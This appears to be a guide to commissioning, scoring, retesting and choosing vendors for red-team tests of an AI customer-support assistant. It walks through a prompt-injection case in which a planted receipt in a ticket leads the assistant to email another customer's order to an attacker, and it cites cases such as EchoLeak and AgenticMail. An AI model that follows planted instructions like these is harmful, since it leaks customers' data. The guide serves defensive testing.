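| Result | Successful | 14 of 100 runs, each in a new session (plausible range 9% to 22%); 0 of 100 with the planted line removed |
| Evidence of effect | Screenshot of a reply | Order service log and captured email, both containing the marker from Ben's record |
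| Cause | The model is vulnerable | In staff sessions, order lookup opens any order, whoever wrote the ticket |
| Proposed fix | Strengthen the prompt | Limit lookups to orders of the ticket's verified sender; confirm with a direct call |

A developer who receives the weak version can't reproduce the attack or tell whether a later change has stopped it. The screenshot doesn't help much either, because a model can generate text saying it sent an email when it didn't.

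The cause needs the most care because it determines the fix. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-57495* describes a flaw in AgenticMail, a set of packages that connect AI agents to email. The software copied the sender, subject and preview of incoming emails word for word into the prompt of an agent that could run commands and edit files. The label "prompt injection" would be accurate, but the developer couldn't tell from it what to change. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), another part of the software already checked the sender in code and refused anyone it couldn't confirm, but this part had no such check.

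Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises OWASP's criteria for red-teaming suppliers. These include having a person confirm every severe finding and providing logs that allow an exact replay of a multi-step attack. A developer can send the model's tool calls from such a log through the rest of the application to see which check was missing. The testers should deliver file A-07 separately from the report, because the file contains a working attack and managers will pass the report around.

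### How CVSS scores the finding

Many reports rate flaws with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 count as Medium, from 7.0 as High and from 9.0 as Critical. The specification for version 4.0, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), comes from a non-profit that supports security incident teams. An assessor answers multiple-choice questions about the attack and the harm, and a calculator turns the answers into a base score. For the planted receipt, the answers might be:

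| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | The receipt arrives by email |
| How complex is the attack? | Low | The same file got past the filter without changes |
| Does it depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Yes | The model follows the instruction only sometimes |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | Anyone can email support |
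| Must someone else take part? | Passively | An employee asks for a summary, as usual |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | The attacker chooses which order to steal |
| Loss of integrity | Low | The assistant sends an email nobody wanted |
| Loss of availability | None | The service keeps running |
| Harm to other systems | None | The order service counts as part of the support system |

These answers give a score of 6.0, or Medium. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, a short code that records every answer. The vector here is CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N. The retailer can use it to find any answer it disagrees with and recalculate the score.

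### Where CVSS fits badly

The 14% success rate isn't part of the calculation. FIRST explicitly leaves the number of attempts out of attack complexity. The question about outside conditions comes closest to covering it, because one of FIRST's examples is a race condition that may take an attacker several attempts to exploit. But the answer can only be yes or no, so an attack that works 14% of the time gets the same score as one that works 0.1% of the time. An assessor could also reasonably answer no, since every copy of the assistant has the same randomness and the attacker needs no special installation. The score would then rise to 7.1 (High).

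To use CVSS, an assessor must also be able to tell where the vulnerable system ends, which is difficult when the harm comes from connected tools. EchoLeak, the attack that took private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, has two official scores under the older version 3.1. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists Microsoft's score of 9.3 (Critical) and NVD's score of 7.5 (High). Microsoft assumed that the attack affected systems beyond the vulnerable one and slightly harmed integrity, while NVD assumed neither. Changing only NVD's assumption about other systems would raise its score to 8.6. Both assessors rated the attack as needing no user interaction, although an employee had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email.

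Scoring the whole attack path helps because, as Kroll notes, prompt injection can go from a minor problem to a serious one when an attacker combines it with another flaw. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies CVSS to complete attack paths against a medical assistant, from gaining control of the prompt to altering a diagnosis. Its results are approximate because it estimates the individual steps from published flaws in other products. The retailer's testers don't need to rely on scores from other products, because they have seen the whole path work.

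Other comparisons suggest that CVSS often gives lower ratings than methods designed to consider more context. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's general risk rating method. The OWASP rating was usually higher, and it was Critical for six threats, compared with none under CVSS. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a study of add-on skills for AI agents, skills that exposed data had an average CVSS score of only 1.84, although a language model used as a judge classified them as suspicious. Neither study shows which rating was right, because neither compared the ratings with actual losses.

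Some suppliers may have a language model choose the CVSS answers from the text of a finding. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested this on 240 bug reports whose CVSS vectors the software's vendors had confirmed, and found that the models tended to err in consistent directions. Such errors don't cancel out over a long report, so a person should check each answer against FIRST's definitions.

### What AIVSS adds

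OWASP has a scoring system for agents, AIVSS, which starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. The calculation has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

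The factor total is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The support assistant gets 1 each for autonomy (it sends email without approval), natural-language control of its tools, and unpredictability. It gets 0.5 each for its tools, use of context, opacity and memory within a session. It gets 0 each for changing identity, working with other agents and modifying itself, for a total of 5.

The threat multiplier is 0.97 when a working exploit exists, even if only the testers have it. CVSS has a similar adjustment, but FIRST counts a proof of concept only if it is public. The mitigation factor is 1 unless the retailer can show that its defences work, so it is 1 here because the filter let the receipt through. The uplift is therefore (10 − 6.0) × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94, and the final score is 7.9, or High.

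| Assumption | CVSS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.0 Medium | 7.9 High |
| Random success doesn't count as an outside condition | 7.1 High | 8.5 High |
| One leaked order is a limited loss of confidentiality | 2.3 Low | 6.0 Medium |
| The assistant summarises every ticket on arrival, without an employee | 8.3 High | 9.1 Critical |
| The filter counts as a partial mitigation | 6.0 Medium | 6.6 Medium |

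How the assessor rates the leak of a single order shifts the CVSS score by 3.7 points, more than any other change in the table, so the report should explain that rating in a sentence. "High" is the better rating here because the attacker can name any order and repeat the attack.

AIVSS usefully accounts for an assistant's ability to act alone, which makes the same injection more dangerous. But its scores are less useful for deciding what to fix first. OWASP's ten worked examples range from Low to Critical under CVSS, while under AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP advises treating scores within the same band as equivalent, which leaves the seven Critical findings unranked.

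The formula also gives some odd results. If an employee had to approve every email, the autonomy rating would fall from 1 to 0, but with the other inputs unchanged the score would fall only from 7.9 to 7.6. A finding with a CVSS score of zero would still get almost 5 for this assistant. OWASP calls the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

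The factor ratings are more useful than the final number. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent before patching the technical flaw. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests ranking an agent's flaws by how much the agent can do alone and whether the effect lasts between sessions, can spread to other agents and can be undone. The retailer can't recall an emailed order, so it should fix this flaw before one that leaves a wrong note on a ticket, even if their scores are close.

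### Why rare but grave outcomes stay on the list

Suppose another planted ticket makes the assistant email out several hundred orders at once, but only in one of 500 runs. If that rate is right and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 such tickets has an 86% chance of at least one success. A single success would be enough to leak the orders, and the retailer couldn't undo the leak.

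Some programmes would reject both this finding and the one about Ben's order. OpenAI (2026) pays outside researchers for reports of prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent, but the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Such a threshold makes sense for a public programme, which has to sort through many submissions, but it would be a mistake to copy it into a penetration test contract. The OWASP AI Exchange advises against dismissing high-impact outcomes just because testers seldom saw them.

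A low success rate can still affect which findings the retailer fixes first. If a fix takes months, the retailer might first deal with an equally harmful attack that works half the time. But the finding with the low rate should stay in the report, with its success rate and worst outcome stated separately, until the retailer removes the access the attack depends on or a named manager accepts the risk.

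### Remedies from weakest to strongest

The proposed fix for Ben's order limits what the assistant can look up. The retailer could also choose a remedy that is quicker to apply but weaker. The table lists the remedies starting with the weakest, though a badly built permission check can be worse than a good filter.

| Remedy | What it leaves in place | Most useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the system prompt | The model still decides, and the tools still obey | Many runs, new wordings and a tester who has read the new prompt |
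| Add or tighten a filter | Anything the filter misses has the same effect as before | Rewordings, encodings and other file formats, plus harmless tickets |
| Require approval for outside email | Employees can approve a bad message | A direct call without approval, and a trial with real reviewers |
| Limit lookups to the verified sender's orders | The model can still mislead staff or leak that sender's data | Direct calls for other customers' orders, and forged senders |
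| Separate reading tickets from using tools | Errors in the few values that pass between them | Planted text in every field, and a check of what the second part receives |

For the last remedy, one model could read the ticket and return only an order number and a category from a fixed list. Ordinary code would check both before a second model could use any tools. The second model would never see the ticket, so the stranger's text would no longer reach the model that sends email. This takes more work, and staff would lose some flexibility because the second model couldn't respond to anything else in the ticket.

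A filter can still be worth adding while the developers build a stronger fix. If they add one, the report should describe the finding as reduced rather than closed, because the order lookup hasn't changed.

### Three rounds of retesting

The testers first repeat the original attack with the same file and the same number of runs. They record whether it worked and how far it got. Suppose the retailer limits lookups to the sender's own orders. In the retest, the model requests Ben's order in 13 of 100 runs, and the order service refuses all 13 requests. The refusals are good evidence that the fix works, because they show that the attack reached the new check.

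If the retailer had reworded the prompt instead, the model might not have requested Ben's order. Though this looks like a better result, it would be weaker evidence, because only the model's response to one file would have changed.

Next, the testers try new variants through every path that leads to the same tool, because a developer may have fixed lookups that start from attachments and forgotten those that start from ticket text or a delivery note. Retesting a permission check takes only a few direct calls for each kind of user, but retesting a prompt or filter takes far more attempts.

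Finally, someone who knows the fix tries to get around it, preferably a tester who didn't propose the fix and who has access to the code and a fixed amount of time, such as a day. For the lookup limit, the tester might forge Ben's address, reply to a ticket that Ben opened, or ask staff to merge two tickets. The AgenticMail flaw needs the same kind of retest, because a sender check is only as reliable as the software's method of verifying the sender.

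The report should give the result of each round separately. "Fixed" could otherwise mean only that the original file no longer works.

### When to test again

OWASP recommends reassessing an agent after a material change to its design, after new kinds of attack appear, and at regular intervals. It also warns that a new combination of parts can be risky even if each part has passed its own test. For the support assistant, the rules might look like this:

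| Change | What to test before release |
|---|---|
| New model, version, settings or fallback model | The full attack list, some new attacks written for that model, and harmless tickets |
| New system prompt | Attacks on every path, and harmless tickets |
| New tool or wider permission | Direct calls to it, and attacks that combine it with existing tools |
| New data source | Whether its text reaches the model, then attacks through it |
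| New filter or text extraction software | Whether test files still reach the model, then attacks and harmless tickets |
| No change for several months | The full list, with attacks published since the last test |

People need to test the assistant again if it is given a refund tool, because no existing test covers a fraudulent refund. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt probably requires only the automatic tests.

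These regression tests run after every change. They should include the retailer's fixed list of past attacks and harmless tickets, the direct permission checks, and the checks that planted text reaches the model. A single failed permission check should stop the release, but attacks on the model need to be run repeatedly. If the planted receipt began working 14% of the time again, 20 runs would have about a 95% chance of catching it.

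The retailer also needs to decide how many successful attacks should stop a release. One is enough if it leaks an order. But if the retailer has decided to tolerate an attack that produces a mildly misleading answer 2% of the time, stopping a release for a single success in 20 runs would block about a third of releases even though nothing had got worse. A limit based on the accepted rate would avoid this.

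Scheduled tests and tests after major changes should include new attacks, checks for harms that a person must judge, and trials of the approval step.

### How to read a report that found nothing

A buyer who reads "We ran 5,000 tests and found no critical vulnerabilities" can't tell whether the testing was thorough or nearly worthless. The supplier may have found several flaws rated High. All 5,000 tests may have gone through the chat window, and the judge may have read only the replies.

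A better report on the support assistant might give these facts:

- **Coverage:** the testers attacked 26 of the 30 cells in 1,980 attempts. Logs show that the planted text reached the model in 1,912 of them, and the other 68 don't count.
- **Effort:** one tester worked for ten days, five of them on attacks by hand, knew how the filters worked and revised the attacks to get past them. Some of the attacks worked on a deliberately weakened copy.
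- **Permissions:** direct calls for other customers' orders failed from every test account that should not have had access.
- **Untested areas:** four cells, the live courier link and the fallback model.

The retailer can rely more on the results of the direct calls than on those of the failed attacks, which apply only to this model, prompt and set of filters. The fallback model is the most urgent gap, because customers may reach it on the busiest days. Each gap should have an owner and a date for testing it or deciding to accept the risk.

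The buyer should also ask for the near misses. In almost 2,000 attempts, the model will probably have requested the wrong order at least once, or a filter will have let through an attack that then failed for another reason. If the report lists none, the testers may not have looked at the logs. If the order service blocked 30 forbidden lookups, the retailer knows that its safety depends on the service's check and that nobody should loosen it for staff convenience.

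## Accreditation of firms and certificates for individual testers

The value of a clean report depends partly on who did the testing, and the retailer has to choose a firm before it sees any results. Suppose a firm bids for next year's test of the support assistant. It says that it is "CREST accredited for AI", has an ISO 27001 certificate and employs certified testers. It also quotes an earlier client, a bank, which calls its own chatbot "independently tested and secure".

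The bid makes claims about a firm, its staff and a product, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is competent | An accreditation, meaning independent recognition that the firm meets a standard | Who will do this test, and how well |
| The person is competent | A certificate, which an individual earns by passing an exam | Whether the exam covered prompt injection |
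| The tested product is secure | A report on that product, with its version and coverage | Whatever the testers left out or the client has since changed |

The firm's accreditation therefore can't support the claim about the bank's chatbot. Salivio (2026), in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*, points out that security still depends on the quality of the particular assessment, and on what the client fixes and how well it monitors the system after launch.

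### CREST's Security Testing of AI accreditation

CREST, a non-profit founded in 2006, sets standards for cybersecurity firms and accredits those that meet them. On 25 August 2026 it launched an accreditation called Security Testing of AI, for firms that test applications built on generative AI. Until then, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, buyers had no independent way to check whether such a firm understood the technology.

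*CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) gives the fullest account of what CREST assesses: the firm's technical expertise, the competence of its testers, its methods and tools, and its governance and quality controls. CREST also assesses how the firm identifies risks specific to AI and what evidence it has for its conclusions.

The standard treats the whole application as the target, including the model, prompts, retrieval, data sources, memory, tools, the software that coordinates them, and any other systems that the model's output affects. This scope closely matches the retailer's inventory. A firm that only types prompts into a chat window should struggle to qualify.

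But this scope describes only what a firm should be able to test. Tarre's account mentions no rule against an accredited firm selling a two-day test of just the chat window, so the retailer needs its own grid of paths and harms, whoever does the work.

Applicants must already hold CREST's ordinary Penetration Testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. This makes sense because testers also need conventional skills, for example to check that users can look up only their own orders.

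By 11 November 2026, four firms had the new accreditation: Capture The Bug, founded in New Zealand; Cyberis Reply and CyberLab, from the UK; and Swarmnetics, from Singapore. They are a tiny share of the market. Tarre reports that the 100 or so firms that signed CREST's separate AI charter make up more than 10% of its members, so CREST has about 1,000 members or fewer. For now, a retailer that accepts bids only from accredited firms will exclude nearly every good tester.

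### What the accreditation leaves unmeasured

The retailer mainly needs to know how many of the assistant's flaws a firm would find. The launch reports by Tarre, Compare the Cloud and IoT Insider don't mention any measurement of this, such as a trial on an application with known flaws, or any minimum share of flaws that a firm must find. The criteria they list mostly concern how a firm works. Good methods probably help, but a firm can document an excellent method without employing anyone who is good at writing attacks.

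A buyer can look for more detail in the standard itself. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* explains that CREST emails its published standards to anyone who fills in a short form. For a test of the support assistant, the most useful things to look for are:

- whether CREST watches a test or only reads documents, and who chooses the sample reports it reads;
- whether testers must revise their attacks to get past the target's defences;
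- whether they must repeat attacks and report success rates with the number of attempts;
- whether they must confirm that planted text reached the model before counting a failed attack;
- how soon CREST assesses the firm again.

If the standard is silent on one of these, the retailer should ask the firm directly.

CREST also accredits the firm without requiring its testers to hold CREST's own certificates. It assesses the testers' skills, experience and any qualifications, and tries to make sure that the team has enough suitable people. This is reasonable in a field where some of the best attackers have no formal qualifications, but it means the retailer can't learn anything specific from the accreditation about the two people who will arrive on Monday.

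The public praise for the standard is weak evidence of its quality. Tim Reed, technical director of the testing firm Sentrium Security, predicted that CREST's AI standards would strengthen buyers' confidence and reward credible firms. But Sentrium intends to apply for accreditation, and Reed worked closely with CREST on the penetration testing standard that applicants must also meet, according to the firm's own article, *Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard* (King, 2025). Reed may well be right, but the retailer should give more weight to buyers who have compared accredited firms with others.

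### The other accreditation, for testing with AI

CREST has a second accreditation with a confusingly similar name, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing. It covers how a firm uses AI in its own work, such as scanning a network or drafting a report, whether or not the system the firm tests contains AI.

| | Security Testing of AI | AI-Enabled Penetration Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question it addresses | Can the firm test AI systems? | Does the firm use AI responsibly when it tests? |
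| Launch | 25 August 2026 | 28 July 2026 |
| Form | Separate standard | Optional addition to the penetration testing standard |
| First firms | Four, by 11 November | Ten, by 3 September |
| Use to the retailer | Some evidence that the firm can test the assistant | Some evidence that the firm will control its AI tools and protect the retailer's data |

*CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) lists the ten firms, which include ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC and Packetlabs. None of them was among the first four to receive the other accreditation. Any of the ten could truthfully say it has a CREST accreditation for AI, and a busy buyer could easily take this as proof that the firm knows how to test a chatbot.

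In CREST's launch announcement, Simpson (2026) describes two sets of requirements, one for how the whole company governs its use of AI and one for AI in penetration tests. More than 50 members had begun the process by launch day. The first ten completed it within about five weeks, which suggests that CREST relied mostly on documents and records, though some assessments may have started earlier.

Formal accreditation offers both the firm and its clients a benefit that a voluntary pledge doesn't. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, explained in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) that the accreditation comes under CREST's complaints and discipline process. If a firm pastes the retailer's source code into a public chatbot, the retailer can complain to CREST, which has the power to act.

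### How testing firms use AI

According to Simpson, the first of two CREST surveys on AI in penetration testing found that 69% of providers already used AI, 76% had increased their use over the past year, and 85% expected clients to demand more openness about it. A reader can't tell how precise these percentages are without knowing how many firms answered.

The second survey covers threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate particular real attackers, mostly against financial firms. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports that 21 of the 26 providers surveyed (81%) used AI beyond experiments. Even if the 26 providers were a random sample, the Wilson interval would run from 62% to 91%, and firms that answer a survey about AI may be keener on it than others.

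None of the eleven regulated providers that answered a question about autonomous AI allowed AI to carry out testing activities on its own, but one commercial provider did. Eleven is a small sample, so by the calculation used earlier for clean test runs, up to 24% of similar firms could still allow it.

The survey also asked which uses most clearly needed a client's explicit approval. Sending client information to an outside AI service was chosen by 92% of respondents, and autonomous testing actions by 62%. The other 38% may still think autonomous actions need approval, since the question was about the clearest cases. But the retailer shouldn't assume a firm will ask for approval. It should find out in advance which AI services the firm uses, where they store data, how long they keep it, and whether their providers train models on it.

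Among providers that used AI to imitate attackers, 86% reported more accurate and realistic tests, though they were judging their own work. AI could also make the imitation worse, according to CREST's report, because biases in a model can produce generic attacks that make different attackers look alike. A supplier that generates all its injections with one model could similarly produce hundreds of tickets that fail for the same reason.

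### What CHECK shows

A UK firm may also mention CHECK, the NCSC's scheme for tests of government systems and critical infrastructure. A CHECK firm can test a retailer's systems too, but the scheme's rules may not apply to that work.

CHECK has stricter rules for individual testers than CREST's accreditation. Each team leader needs a professional title at Principal level or above from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body, and each team member needs one at Practitioner level. CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* gives the deadlines for these titles as March 2025 for leaders and March 2026 for members. Leaders and members also need government security clearance and a current technical certificate, for which CREST gives its own CCT for leaders and CRT for members as examples.

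The NCSC also looks at firms' work. To join, a firm submits two recent test reports written by a proposed team leader, according to The Cyber Scheme, a UK body that examines testers. The NCSC then randomly samples its members' work throughout the year. This is better evidence than a policy document because the NCSC sees what the firm delivered to clients. But a report doesn't contain the flaws its author missed. A reviewer can spot a vague finding or a poor remedy, but would have to test the system again to discover a successful injection that the author missed, such as the planted receipt.

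None of this concerns language models, which is the larger problem for the retailer. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) warns buyers in some sectors that the NCSC hasn't assessed any CHECK firm's ability to research and analyse specialist technologies, such as the operational technology that runs industrial equipment. It advises these buyers to take extra steps to verify a firm's claims. The guide doesn't mention AI, but the same advice seems right for it, especially as CHECK's minimum tests don't include prompt injection.

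According to the NCSC, a CHECK test team must have an appropriate mix of expertise for the technologies in the target system. A public body that commissions a CHECK test of a chatbot can therefore ask the firm who supplies the expertise in language models and what experience that person has. The NCSC also considers it inadequate to rely heavily on automated scanners without interpreting their results. That rule appears under infrastructure testing, but it would be a good one to apply to a supplier who runs Garak and delivers the output without interpreting it.

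### ISO 27001, SOC 2 and ISO 42001

ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 concern how an organisation manages itself. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside auditor checks that the organisation has identified its risks and chosen controls, and that it keeps reviewing them. A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard for AI, similar in approach to ISO/IEC 27001, and covers areas such as responsibilities, risk assessment and the effects of AI systems on people.

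A testing firm's ISO 27001 certificate or good SOC 2 report is relevant because the firm will hold the retailer's prompts, logs and working attack files. Anyone who stole file A-07 before the retailer fixed order lookup could use it the same day. ISO 42001 might reassure the retailer about how the firm manages its own AI tools, much as AI-Enabled Penetration Testing would. None of these is evidence that the firm's testers can make a model follow a planted instruction.

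The certificates can also mislead when the maker of an AI product holds them. *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical company assistant whose vendor supplies all the required compliance certificates. The security team tries some prompts and is satisfied, but weeks later an employee extracts the whole system prompt in a casual conversation. A leaked prompt may be a minor matter, but the mistake is plausible. An auditor could properly certify that a vendor assesses its AI risks every quarter even if the vendor's assistant emails orders to strangers.

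The retailer should also read each certificate or report itself, because a logo doesn't show what was covered or which controls failed. An ISO 27001 certificate may cover only one office or service, and the testing team may work elsewhere. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor lists any exceptions, meaning controls that didn't work as described.

### What UK guidance asks of testers

The UK has a voluntary code of practice for the security of AI systems. Under the code, as quoted in the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, organisations "shall" test a system before deploying it and "should" use independent testers whose technical skills are relevant to their AI systems. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so an organisation could follow the code's requirements and still do all the testing itself.

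In a chatbot example close to the retailer's case, the guide recommends hiring accredited outside penetration testers and including OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications in the scope. It also recommends adding threats such as indirect injection through uploaded PDFs to the annual penetration test.

The guide refers readers to CHECK to find testers. CHECK firms have an established accreditation, but the NCSC hasn't assessed them on AI. The guide predates CREST's Security Testing of AI, the first accreditation in these sources to cover both parts of the recommendation. Until more firms have it, most buyers will need to find an accredited penetration testing firm and check its AI skills themselves.

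European guidance is similar. In December 2025 ETSI published EN 304 223, a standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. One provision calls for independent testers with skills relevant to the AI technology in use, according to Intertek's *ETSI establish a baseline cybersecurity standard for AI*. Intertek sells such testing, so it has a reason to highlight that provision. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that the UK government plans to align its code with the new standard, and that a document on assessing conformity was still in development.

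The phrase "relevant skills" is sensible but hard to enforce, because a firm could cite a tester with ten years of web experience, a data scientist with no experience attacking systems, or someone who passed a multiple-choice exam last month. The retailer has to decide which skills count. For the support assistant, these might include experience planting instructions in documents and tracing the results through an application's tools.

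### Certificates for individual testers

Exams in AI security are new. Korinchak (2026), in *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role*, counts three large certification bodies that now offer them: CompTIA, ISACA and GIAC. CompTIA launched its exam, SecAI+, on 17 February 2026. Many testers will instead have an older certificate in penetration testing. The table compares some certificates of both kinds. Issuers revise their exams, so a buyer should check the outline that applied when the tester sat the exam.

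| Certificate | Type of exam | Main subject | Prompt injection | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompTIA SecAI+ | Multiple choice, with some simulated tasks | Securing AI systems, using AI in security work, some governance | One topic among many | Every three years |
| ISACA AAISM | Multiple choice | Governance and risk, for experienced security managers | Mainly as a risk to manage | Continuing training |
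| GIAC GAIPS, GOAA and GASAE | Check each outline for practical tasks | Differs by exam | Differs by exam | Every four years |
| GIAC GPEN | Multiple choice and practical tasks | Attacks on conventional systems | Little or none | Every four years |
| OffSec OSCP+ | Practical, lasting almost 24 hours, followed by a written report | Attacks on networks and servers | Little or none | Every three years |
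| CREST CRT | Practical tasks | Attacks on networks and web applications | Little or none | Every three years |
| CREST CCT | Written and practical | The same at a senior level, with separate infrastructure and application versions | Little or none | Every three years |

A buyer who wants proof of both attacking skill and AI knowledge may have to look for them in different certificates, because the practical exams with the longest record mostly predate prompt injection, while SecAI+ and AAISM largely test knowledge. A tester with OSCP+ has broken into several machines within a time limit and explained in writing how they did it. That skill would help in testing order lookup and the ticket screen, but the certificate wouldn't show whether the tester can write a receipt containing instructions that a model will follow.

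AAISM might suit the manager at the retailer who signs off on accepted risks, but it would be a poor reason to choose someone to attack the assistant. OSCP+ would likewise be a poor reason to choose someone to write the company's AI policy.

The abbreviated names of GIAC's three AI exams don't make clear what they cover. As with CREST's two accreditations, the retailer should check whether each exam covers attacking AI systems or using AI to attack or defend other systems. OffSec and Hack The Box, training companies known for practical exercises, also teach attacks on AI systems. If a tester lists one of their AI courses, the retailer should ask whether it ended in a supervised exam, since some badges only record that a person completed the lessons.

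To judge an unfamiliar certificate, the retailer can look for an exam in which the candidate must attack a working application, inject an instruction through a document or web page, and prove an effect through a tool. An examiner should also mark the candidate's report. An exam with all of these would be close to the retailer's own test. If the candidate only has to make a chatbot reveal a secret word, the exam covers direct injection but barely tests injection through tickets or the misuse of tools.

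Even in a good exam, candidates know that the target has a flaw, because the examiners put it there. In a real test, someone who has found nothing after four days has to judge whether to keep trying, change approach or conclude that the defences work.

A certificate's age also matters, because an exam passed in February 2026 couldn't have covered OWASP's August list or the attacks researchers published over the summer. Three or four years between renewals is reasonable for knowledge of networks, but long for knowledge of attacks on models. The retailer should ask what a certified tester has done recently, and treat a certificate from 2024 as evidence of general ability.

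### Do credentials predict what a tester will find?

There seems to be no published evidence that any of these credentials predicts how many flaws a tester will find in a language model application. This is unsurprising for Security Testing of AI, which the first firms received less than a month ago.

Credentials can still be useful despite the lack of evidence. A small retailer may get 15 bids and have nobody who can tell a good attack plan from a bad one. An accreditation shows that someone with more expertise has looked at the firm's methods, and it gives the retailer somewhere to complain. Security Testing of AI could also improve firms that adopt its whole-system scope in order to pass. A practical exam at least involves directly observing a person attack something.

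If good firms are more likely to apply, accreditation will help buyers find them even if it doesn't improve them. Showing that accreditation achieves CREST's broader aim of raising standards takes stronger evidence, because firms would have to improve as a result of the process.

A rough calculation shows how much a buyer might learn. Suppose that 30% of testing firms would find the attack in which a planted receipt makes the assistant email out Ben's order, and that these firms are twice as likely as the others to hold the accreditation. The chance that an accredited firm would find the attack is then:

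(0.3 × 2) ÷ (0.3 × 2 + 0.7) = 46%

Both inputs are invented, but they show why accreditation is more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for making the final choice. With these numbers, the accredited firm would still be slightly more likely to miss the attack than to find it. A firm without accreditation would still have almost exactly a 30% chance of finding the attack, because nearly all the good firms lack accreditation too.

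Someone could test the link directly by giving accredited and unaccredited firms the same practice application, with known flaws planted in it, and counting how many each firm finds. With only four accredited firms, only a very one-sided result would be convincing. If accreditation made no difference and there were no ties, four accredited firms would all outscore four unaccredited ones one time in 70. If one unaccredited firm beat just one accredited firm, the result would still be fairly convincing, since chance would produce a result at least that favourable to accreditation one time in 35. With two such upsets, the result would fail the usual 5% test. CREST could run a larger trial as more firms qualify, and publishing the results would help buyers more than further endorsements would.

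The best evidence about individual attackers comes from competitions such as Gray Swan's, where one participant wrote the most widely effective attacks. The organisers counted only whether attacks worked, so certificates made no difference to the scores. The retailer should be wary of a selection rule that would reject such a person for not having a certificate.

A reasonable compromise is for the retailer to require an established penetration testing accreditation, or good evidence of equivalent controls, because the firm will handle sensitive material and can damage systems. The retailer can count Security Testing of AI and individual AI certificates in a bidder's favour without requiring them. It should base most of its decision on sample work and a practical trial.

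### Checking a claim in a public register

A logo in a bid is easy to copy, and an accreditation can lapse, so the retailer should go directly to the issuer's website to check each claim, rather than follow a link in the bid.

| Claim | Where to check | What should match |
|---|---|---|
| CREST accreditation | CREST's online directory | The company's legal name and the exact accreditation |
| CHECK membership | The NCSC's list of assured providers | The company's name and current status |
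| UK professional title | The UK Cyber Security Council's register | The person's name, level and specialism in security testing |
| Exam certificate | The issuer's verification page | The person's name, the exam and the expiry date |
| ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 | The body that issued the certificate, or UKAS CertCheck in the UK | The company, the sites and services covered, and whether the issuer is itself accredited |
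| SOC 2 | No public register; ask the firm for the report | The type, period, systems covered and exceptions |

Suppose the retailer looks up the firm that described itself as "CREST accredited for AI". The directory lists it for Penetration Testing and AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, but not for Security Testing of AI. The firm's claim was literally true, and the accreditation counts in the firm's favour if it plans to use AI tools, but it isn't evidence that the firm can test the support assistant.

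Other CREST labels don't mean that a firm is accredited. More than 100 firms have signed its AI charter, a public commitment to use AI responsibly. CREST also recognises firms that are still working towards accreditation, in stages called Pathway and Pathway+. Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation* distinguishes these stages from full accreditation, which involves an in-depth review of a firm's services, security, staff and governance. A firm at either stage may be good but hasn't yet passed that review.

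The company listed in the register should also be the one that signs the contract and employs the testers. A large group may have one accredited subsidiary but sign the contract through another, or pass the work to a subcontractor. If a firm says it was accredited too recently to be listed, the retailer can ask CREST to confirm it.

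## Checking a tester before and during the contract

After checking the registers, the retailer has a shortlist of five firms whose accreditations and certificates are genuine, but it doesn't yet know which would find the planted receipt. The remaining checks are an interview, a look at past work, calls to earlier clients and a paid trial. Each takes more effort than the one before, so the retailer should drop firms as it goes and run the trial with only two.

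### OWASP's criteria for suppliers

OWASP (2026) published version 1.0 of its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* on 4 February. The guide covers testing firms and automated tools, and aims to help buyers tell thorough testing from a set of jailbreaks. It divides the systems to be tested into simple and advanced ones, as Help Net Security's summary explains:

| | Simple systems | Advanced systems |
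|---|---|---|
| Examples | Customer chatbots, internal assistants, retrieval from company documents | Agents that call tools, several agents working together, systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools |
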